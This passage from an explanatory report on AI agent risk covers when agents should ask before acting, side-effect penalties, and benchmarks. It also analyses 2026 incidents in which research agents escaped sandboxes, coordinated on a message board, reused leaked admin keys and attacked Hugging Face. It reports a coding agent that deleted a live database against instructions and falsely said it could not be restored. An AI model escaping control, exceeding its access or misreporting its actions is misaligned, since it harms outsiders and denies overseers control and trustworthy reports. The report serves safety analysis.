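so the agent would do better to do nothing. If somebody can repair the mistake for 5, the expected value becomes

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 5 = 8.5.$$

The agent is just as likely to be wrong as before, but now it should act. If asking the user costs 1 and always prevents the mistake, asking first is worth

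$$0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8.$$

The agent should therefore ask before the irreversible action and go ahead with the repairable one.

More generally, if a mistake has probability $p$ and causes a loss $L$, and asking causes a loss $c$, asking is better than acting when $pL > c$. With the numbers above, the agent should ask about the irreversible action if the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%, and about the repairable one only if it is above 20%. An agent that is 99% sure should therefore still ask before the irreversible action, but one that is 85% sure can take the repairable action without asking.

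This assumes that the user notices every mistake. If she notices only half of them and approves the rest, asking first is worth −2, which is worse than doing nothing. She has to notice at least 60% for the agent to break even.

An agent's incentives may also differ from its user's. If its scorer gives 10 for a finished task and nothing otherwise, acting straight away is worth 9 to the agent and asking first is worth 8, even when the user would lose 200 from a mistake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that common benchmarks create this incentive. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders for current web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

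*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether an agent takes the stakes into account by using pairs of scenarios that differ only in how serious a mistake would be. It also distinguishes asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") from asking for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?"), since an agent might be good at one and bad at the other.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more general version of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who builds on wild land can't get the wilderness back, while one who waits can still build later. If waiting will reveal more about what the land is worth, the developer has an extra reason to wait, because building now gives up the chance to use that information. This holds even for a developer who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value of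 keeping such a choice open "option value".

In the example, an agent that could find out for certain whether the action was a mistake before taking it would gain 9 on average. Without that information, the most it can gain on average is 0 if the action is irreversible and 8.5 if it is repairable. Finding out first therefore adds 9 to the average gain when the action is irreversible, but only 0.5 when it is repairable.

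Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If an agent guarding a network sees an intruder copying files and waits until morning for approval, the company can't make those files secret again. So a rule to do nothing when in doubt is safe only where doing nothing leaves the important options open.

### Penalising side effects

Several researchers have tried to build this caution into an agent's reward, so that designers don't have to list every side effect they want it to avoid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty when an agent makes states of the world harder to reach. The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta \cdot d$, where $\beta$ sets how much side effects matter and

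$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state, and $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in $S$.

For example, a world with two vases, each whole or broken, has four states. If both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one puts two states out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the penalty is 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other. The task reward can still outweigh the penalty, so an agent making an omelette can break eggs.

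Oddly, in a world with a hundred vases, the formula still gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the first, as much as for breaking the other 99 put together. This is a version of Thorstad's complaint about counting states, since the penalty depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, but somebody then has to supply the weights.

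Using the starting state as the baseline causes another problem, because it gives the agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes other people want. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt because, if the customer ate it, the agent could no longer reach any state in which the sushi was intact.

If the baseline is instead the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may undo the good it has done. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. It collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase was broken in the baseline.

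Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step and projecting both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. But if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash, so the method doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$ that have nothing to do with the task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could go on to collect for goal $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

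$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could still collect 10 for each after doing nothing. If an action changes these amounts to 4 and 13, the changes are 6 and 3, which add up to 9. Dividing by 20, the total for doing nothing, gives 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the value used in the main experiments, the agent loses about 0.3 of reward.

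The auxiliary goals can be random. Actions such as breaking expensive equipment affect many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few random goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The full method passed all five of the researchers' tests, while the original version of relative reachability failed two.

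Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Stealing a password has the same effect, so the penalty would in principle discourage agents from searching for access as they did in July, whereas relative reachability would not, because it counts only losses. But the penalty could also discourage an agent from repairing a broken server, since that makes the agent more capable too. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every difference can hinder desirable change more than penalising losses alone.

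Attainable utility preservation can make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough. In the grid worlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. A simplified version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off switch, because the effect on its future looked small at that step.

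A more recent method sets $\lambda$ while the agent is running. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the $Q$ values with any scoring function the designer chooses and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is more reassuring for small mistakes than for irreversible ones, because a low average rate still allows a single disaster.

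All these methods also need a model of what an action will change. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world. For an office agent, the model would have to include what customers know and who has copied a file. Otherwise, the penalty would miss the effects that are hardest to reverse.

### Side effects in ordinary work

The July attacks happened in security tests, but agents also make unauthorised changes during routine office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint that also has an open support ticket. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also added a comment to the ticket without being asked.

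The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change, and a scorer that checked only the result would have passed those runs. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced all of the models tested.

The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the benchmark counted any change made before asking for clarification as a violation. These tasks had no real goal to achieve, so they inflate the number of "successful" runs with side effects. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

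SABENCH also measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused harm. Three people judged a sample of the changes, and where a majority reached a firm view, they agreed with the benchmark 92% of the time. But there was no firm majority view on 28 of 106 changes, so whether a change was authorised is often debatable. The benchmark's closest measure of irreversibility is its count of unauthorised changes that people outside the workspace could see, such as an email to a customer, which occurred in 7.6% of runs.

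Ambiguity was the largest source of trouble. Every model had standing instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks the model made a change first. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers, with access to their files and applications. When told to "Protect the environment", it deleted some of the files in its workspace.

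Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent took "environment" to mean its computing environment, partly because it had stored notes from earlier work on files. By the definitions used here, this was a plain error because deleting the files did nothing for the user's goal. The files belonged to a test, and the audit covered only 34 cases, all using one model, MiniMax M2.1. Still, the agent failed every case designed around an ambiguous instruction, filling in the missing details and taking a drastic action, such as a broad deletion.

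Agents have also deleted data that people needed. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told it to make no changes without permission. According to the account and screenshots he posted online, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he couldn't restore it. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. The opposite mistake, wrongly believing that a deletion can be undone, is more dangerous.

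### Whether agents can repair their own mistakes

The expected-value example made a repairable mistake seem to do little harm, but somebody has to notice and repair it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They collected 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary tasks, restored the situation just after each one and let 12 models continue from there.

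A complete recovery meant correcting the error and finishing the task without damaging anything else. In tasks with a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did this in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% when it received a repair plan. Telling most models that an error had occurred, or even where, made almost no difference. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the usual test of success had left the error in place, including cases where the agent had paid someone twice.

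With these results, acting without asking in the example is worth about −5.7, if a mistake counts as −5 when the agent repairs it and −200 when it doesn't, and the agent repairs 27% of its mistakes. A person may be better at repairing the mistake, but only if the agent reports it. In customer-service tasks without a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

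Dokme and colleagues showed how to fix 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 could not be fixed. Whether the other 57 could be fixed is unknown. They also followed 30 runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. In the nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself, so noticing the error immediately would not have helped. In 14 others, the error could still be repaired when the run ended. Better recovery would help with these 14, but only a check before the action would have helped with the nine.

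### What asking for confirmation achieves

The simplest check is to tell the agent to ask before it acts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a prompt that told three models to stop and ask before changing anything visible to outsiders or anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the prompt reduced the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52–71%. For GPT-5.4, changes visible to outsiders fell from 12.2% of runs to none. The share of runs that achieved the goal also fell, by 13–17 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't simulate a conversation after the agent asks, so unanswered questions probably account for much of this drop.

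Software can also enforce the pause. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that users had falsely accused of making a mistake, which can lead an agent to "correct" work that was right. A gate that blocked destructive calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut these corrections by about 72%. Agents with the gate still admitted to mistakes they hadn't made more often than agents given a written rule requiring evidence, so the gate worked mainly by stopping their actions. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's preliminary tests, enforced pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and left 75–92% of the authorised scenarios usable.

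A gate needs a way to identify dangerous calls. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to models, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the result differed from their own draft label. The labels would require the user's approval for 20 tools that the marks would let through, and the marks would require it for 41 that the labels would let through. Because the labels are drafts, this doesn't show which source was right. But if an agent and its gate rely on the same wrong mark, both will fail at once.

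More detailed classes didn't reduce the number of interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate based on their classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs. It would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes data. Someone asked that often may start approving calls without reading them, which makes asking less useful because she catches fewer mistakes.

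The alternative is to train the model to recognise dangerous calls itself. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried this with small open models. They classed each tool by its effect and trained the models on examples of asking for confirmation before any destructive action, such as sending an email. In 498 office tasks, their main model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls before training, and its first trained version made none.

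The models' habit of confirming irreversible actions, learned with office tools, did not carry over to unfamiliar tools. In an online shop that the models had never seen in training, the original Qwen3-4B paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks. The first two trained versions did so 37 and 24 times, although their instructions still required them to confirm irreversible actions. Training had apparently tied the habit to the names of the office tools and weakened the model's existing tendency to ask before spending money. Three other small models also got worse at asking for confirmation.

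Kovalenko and Redchych then added each tool's effect to the description the model reads and renamed some of the office tools during training. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. Another version, trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't fulfil, made 64 unconfirmed calls. Larger models may generalise better, but the result is a reason not to judge an agent's caution only on tools it has trained with.

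Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats unfamiliar tools as irreversible unless it has trusted information about them. Whether the agent asks the user then no longer depends on how the model tends to behave, but every new tool adds to the questions the user has to answer.

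## Whether to model agent risk as rare malfunction or as structural

If an agent does something nobody can undo, repairing the fault that allowed it only helps with later cases, and how much it helps depends on why the harm happened. The rare-malfunction model attributes harm to occasional, largely independent faults that people can count and fix one by one. In the structural model, harm is an expected result of how goals, capability, access and incentives combine, so fixing individual faults does not stop it from recurring.

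### What each model predicts after a repair

Imagine a test environment with ten weaknesses, any one of which would let an agent out. The agent finds each weakness with probability $p$, independently of the others, so its chance of finding at least one of $n$ weaknesses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The table shows this chance for a weakness that is hard to find and for one that is fairly easy to find.

| Weaknesses left | Chance of escape if $p$ = 1% | Chance of escape if $p$ = 30% |
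|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 97.2% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 83.2% |

Fixing half the weaknesses roughly halves the risk when $p$ is 1%, as the rare-malfunction model predicts. When $p$ is 30%, most of the risk remains because an agent that misses one weakness usually finds another, as the structural model predicts.

Both columns come from the same formula, so the two models can be seen as opposite ends of a scale. A system can move along that scale even if nobody changes its defences, because $p$ rises when the agent is more capable, runs for longer or gets a tip from another agent. A repair policy that worked well for last year's agents may therefore have little effect on this year's.

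### Two meanings of "structural"

Some researchers use "structural" to describe a technical system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents whatever their operators do. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises the two properties of such systems: their parts interact in complex ways that operators can't follow, and the parts are tightly coupled, so trouble in one spreads quickly to others. The usual remedies conflict, because decentralising a system loosens the coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising it does the reverse.

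OpenAI's internal package store fits this description. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, but the agents all used the same store, so a service for installing software also became a way for them to exchange messages and reach the internet. The staff who dealt with the store's failure in early July did not understand how these uses were connected.

The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further than Perrow in one respect. As *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains, her approach to safety starts from the observation that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, and it doesn't expect a single root cause. Some of AISI's runs come close to this kind of accident, because everything except the agents worked as AISI had planned, and the agents still acted against outsiders. AISI had opened the internet connection and switched off the safety filters on purpose, the sandbox held,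 and in some runs the prompt correctly explained how to solve the exercise.

Other researchers use "structural" for the effects of incentives and competition. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They wanted analysts to also ask whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and performance, and whether it makes competition look winner-take-all. GovAI's summary of the article gives the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, which could happen without a malicious user or a faulty system.

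A related idea is the "safety tax", which is what developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the more a safety measure requires developers to give up, the more reason they have not to adopt it. They mention the proposal to build only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, which would certainly prevent a catastrophe but hardly any developer would accept.

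Either meaning can apply without the other. AISI does not sell models, so commercial competition can't directly explain why it gave its agents open internet access. A company with well-designed test systems might still release a model too early because a rival is about to release one. Better engineering would help in AISI's case but would do little to prevent the early release.

### How some organisations avoid accidents

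Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable has critics. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators responded by studying organisations that operate dangerous technology but avoid accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. The best-known examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. One habit of these organisations is to treat a small anomaly as a possible sign of a failure that nobody has yet seen.

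By this standard, OpenAI could have prevented the July attack. When its staff discovered on 27 June that agents were misusing the package store, they let the run continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

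*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow distinguished normal accidents from disasters that involved serious managerial failures and that the technology did not make inevitable. The July attack may belong with the latter, because people chose to connect thousands of agents to one store and could have chosen otherwise. Calling the risk structural can wrongly suggest that nobody was responsible.

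However, the high-reliability organisations in these studies had years to get used to equipment that changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Even a careful organisation can therefore rely on outdated experience with earlier agents. AISI, for example, had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

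Dietterich also argues that in high-risk applications, the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a sailor who sees something dangerous is supposed to report it. OpenAI's agents fell well short of this standard, and METR found none that had warned a human.

### Whether the same conditions recur

The structural model assumes that goals, capability and access keep occurring together across deployments. The incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's used a connection that was open by mistake, and AISI's used one that was open on purpose. The faults differed, and AISI's decision may not count as one, but the agents did much the same thing in all three cases.

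The three are not fully independent, though. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both OpenAI's incident and AISI's, and Claude Mythos 5 took part in both Anthropic's and AISI's. All the agents were doing security exercises with their usual safety filters switched off. The timing of the disclosures also makes the incidents look more clustered than they were. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April but came to light in July only because OpenAI's announcement prompted a search.

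The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, inventing results or hiding what they had done. This shows that such behaviour recurs across companies, but a count of incidents doesn't measure how often it happens per run.

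### New routes within two days

OpenAI's repairs to the package store come closer to a direct test of the two models. On 5 July, after the store broke down, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' logins. Staff brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. They had blocked the routes the agents had used, restricted what agents could ask the store to do, and stopped giving new runs a shared login.

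The repairs seemed to work at first. Around midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and an agent reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. By that afternoon, agents also had a new message board.

This is weaker support for the structural model than it looks, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new route, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. The speed of the recurrence therefore doesn't show that a typical agent would have found a way out. But once agents could share tools for getting online, one rare discovery was enough to get many of them online.

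The old and new routes also went through the same software, so a supporter of the malfunction model can argue that OpenAI had one unusually weak component and had only partly fixed it. On 20 July the company blocked agents' access to the store, and it later removed the store from that research environment. A fairer test is whether agents find other ways out after these changes, but OpenAI published its report in August, too early to answer this.

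An episode on 19 July is harder to attribute to a single weak component. Agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access without having to repeat the earlier agents' discoveries. The model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its later training differed. Stopping one group of agents does not end an incident if another group can use what the first group left.

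The early-July repairs also didn't address most of the agents' reasons for looking. Many tasks still had no known solution, and training had rewarded the model for going out of bounds. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### When safeguards fail together

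Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The standard approach, called defence in depth, is to use several, so that one can stop an agent when another fails. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001,$$

or once in a million. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three. The probability is then

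$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^3 \approx 0.001,$$

or about once in a thousand. A small amount of sharing has made the combined failure a thousand times more likely. Adding a fourth safeguard hardly helps if the same cause disables it too, whereas a fourth independent safeguard in the first calculation would have reduced the risk to one in 100 million.

Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they always fail at the same time. They compare seven methods of aligning AI with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the failures overlap. They infer that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails under different conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The comparison is theoretical, and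 nobody knows whether the real overlap is closer to a tenth or a half.

Measurements of ordinary errors suggest that the correlation between different models' failures won't be zero. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

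In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. In the original, Leveson and John Knight asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues ran 48 agent-written versions on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

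Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A badly specified task can lead different agents to the same mistake, much as many agents in OpenAI's tests looked for another method when their tasks were unsolvable. Even so, when three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Having several safeguards is therefore still worthwhile, although shared failures are a reason to doubt very small failure estimates like one in a million.

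Copies of one model are likely to share more failures than different models do. METR found that 533 agents were active on the message board at the height of the attack and that over 90% quickly joined in. Almost all of them ran on the same research model. If each agent had decided independently with a 50% chance of joining, a share that high would almost never occur.

Similarity is only part of the explanation, because the agents were also talking to one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) attributes the main danger in closely connected groups more to agents trusting one another, even when some are doing harm, than to agents separately reaching the same decision. Both were possible in July, and developers could distinguish the two by running the same copies with and without a shared message board.

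Shared failures matter most when one AI model has to watch another. In OpenAI's product, a second model reviews risky tool calls before the agent makes them. OpenAI ran this review system on some records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. But a reviewer with training similar to the agent's may miss the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also argues that when one kind of model writes, defends and tests software, a flaw the model tends to overlook can pass through all three stages.

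Buying the reviewer from another company may not be enough either. The number of suppliers can overstate how different a set of models is, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). OpenAI now calls for security controls that are "multiple, overlapping, and independent". The first two are easy to check on a diagram of the system, but checking independence requires measuring how often the controls fail on the same cases.

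### The case for malfunction

OpenAI calls its incident an outlier involving "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which included impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. If all three have to coincide, removing any one should prevent a repeat.

None of the three conditions was rare at the time, however. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks in the benchmark, the company had trained its research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The conditions also made one another more likely, because an agent with an impossible task searches for longer and so is more likely to find a message board. Three unrelated conditions that each hold in a tenth of runs coincide in one run in a thousand, but if the first always leads to the other two, they coincide in one run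 in ten. The combination may well have surprised OpenAI, but it was not necessarily rare.

OpenAI's remedies also don't fit its diagnosis well, because it wouldn't need them if it expected only isolated faults. Its new design assumes that any run, service or machine may fall under an agent's control, including through an undiscovered flaw. OpenAI also plans to have AI agents regularly attack its own systems to look for gaps, on the grounds that people keep introducing new ones by accident.

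Anthropic puts its three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. It lists several ordinary precautions that might have prevented them, such as checking every path to the internet before a test began and watching the records while it ran. A company can fix these things, and Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it will. But the two risk models disagree about whether the harm will recur, and finding the operation more at fault than the model doesn't settle that, because operational failures can recur too. A misunderstanding between two companies caused these incidents, and more misunderstandings are likely as developers test more models with more outside partners.

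The security expert Bruce Schneier offers a reading that fits neither model neatly. In Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he notes that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published the exact prompt, and he concludes that the agents found loopholes without breaking any rules, like a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't want. A commenter on his post quotes the prompt as telling agents not to give up if their first approach failed, but to try other methods and tools. On this account, the agents did what they had been told, so nothing malfunctioned.

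Schneier's reading fits the AISI case, where the instructions did not rule out approaching strangers, but not the OpenAI case, where the agents had instructions against other methods and often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Even in the AISI case, it doesn't settle whether agent risk is a rare malfunction or structural. AISI can close the loopholes it has found, but the two models differ on how many would remain.

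The switched-off safeguards are better evidence for treating agent risk as rare malfunction. OpenAI says the filters in its products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. AISI tested the models in configurations that are not sold, and it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. This suggests that a customer who uses one of these models for ordinary work faces a much smaller risk.

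The companies are still exposed. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a new model could be has to test it without filters, and OpenAI says that its research runs often lack the safeguards it uses in products. The condition that made these incidents possible therefore returns with every new model, when developers know the model least. The malfunction view may describe a customer's risk fairly well, while the structural view describes the risk inside the laboratories. AISI similarly sees a shift towards harm from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research, alongside harm from people who misuse public models.

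### Six in 141,006 or ten in 122

Supporters of the malfunction model can also point out how few runs were affected. Anthropic found successful break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 8%, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. Much of this gap comes from what the two organisations counted, so differences between the models can't explain all of it.

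Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI included failed attempts. Anthropic divided by every run, on any exercise, in which Claude could have reached the internet, though Claude may have had no reason to look outside in many of them. AISI divided by runs on two difficult exercises with the internet deliberately open. Four of the six runs Anthropic counted were attempts at the same exercise. If Claude had attempted that exercise 40 times (an invented figure), its rate there would have been 10%, close to AISI's.

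OpenAI's incident can look rare or almost universal in the same way.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: runs with a successful break-in, out of all runs that could have reached the internet | 0.004% |
| OpenAI: agents that attacked Hugging Face, out of all the agents launched in the tests | A few per cent at most |
| AISI: runs with an unsanctioned action, out of all runs | 8% |
| OpenAI: agents that attacked Hugging Face, out of those that used the message board | 58% |
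| OpenAI: agents that joined the attack, out of those active on the board at its height | Over 90% |

These rates are all correct. The 0.004% helps estimate how many old records a review must search to find a case, and the 90% helps predict what a new agent will do when it finds hundreds of others attacking a company. Problems start when people quote a rate without saying which group of runs it describes.

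Neither Anthropic's rate nor AISI's predicts what will happen in ordinary use. Ordinary users rarely ask an agent to break into anything, and they work with filters and fuller instructions, so the rate could be far lower. But they often connect agents to real email accounts and company files, where an agent can do damage without escaping its environment. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

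A low rate can also mean many incidents. If Anthropic's rate applied to a service that ran a million tasks a day, the service would have about 43 break-ins a day. Even if safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, it would have about three a week. This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, as it would if each break-in were a separate malfunction. Under the structural model, the rate changes as agents become more capable, get more access or start to influence one another.

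### Looking for faults or for dangerous states

A safety analyst who accepts the malfunction model lists the components, estimates how often each one fails, and works out which combinations of failures cause harm. The analyst then prioritizes repairs to the components that contribute most to the risk. This works well when the list is nearly complete and the failures are nearly independent.

Leveson's approach starts from the losses people want to prevent. The analyst identifies the system states that could lead to those losses, which are called hazards. Engineers then redesign the system so that it can't enter those states, or add controls that bring it back to normal. In an AI test, one hazard would be that an agent can send commands to a computer outside the test. The analyst doesn't have to predict how the agent would reach that computer, because the hazard is the same whether the route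 is an unknown flaw, a mistaken network setting or a connection that somebody opened on purpose.

OpenAI's two sets of repairs show the practical difference. In early July it blocked the particular routes its staff had found. After the attack it required stronger sandboxes for its riskiest runs and added separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and around the wider group of machines. The later repairs deal with the hazard directly, but they also make the tests less convenient and less realistic, and the pressure to relax the restrictions will return when somebody needs an agent to download software.

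A mixture of the two approaches is probably best. A company has to fix known flaws whatever else it does, and a list of hazards still depends on somebody thinking of the right losses. Before May 2026, OpenAI's list of risks left out conversation between agents, and an analyst using Leveson's method could have missed it too.

### Who investigates, and how far back

Under the malfunction model, investigators can stop once they have found the fault and confirmed that the repair works, but under the structural model they also have to ask why the conditions for the fault existed. The psychologist James Reason distinguished the active failure that directly causes an accident from the latent failures behind it, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) applies his work to AI. In OpenAI's case, the active failure was the agents' break-in. The latent failures included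 a login that many runs shared, a warning in June that led to no change, and managers who did not know about the message board.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

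A full investigation would require far more access than METR had at OpenAI, where the agreement excluded investigating causes in training. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff, read complete records and search the training data for similar incidents. It would also like developers to retrain models without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Since a full investigation could take months, METR suggests publishing narrower findings first.

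METR calls these root-cause investigations, a phrase that Leveson's followers distrust because it suggests there is one cause to find. The questions are broad enough to avoid this problem. Retraining could help settle the dispute between the two models. If removing a few faulty tasks from training made the behaviour disappear, that would favour the malfunction model, whereas its return through other tasks would favour the structural one.

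After their incidents, both Anthropic and AISI said they were arranging independent reviews by METR. Anthropic planned to provide all the records and let METR run the relevant models.

### What the law can reach

The European Union may be the first to apply its AI law to incidents like these. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had asked both companies for information in October, including whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent these requests and was still assessing the replies.

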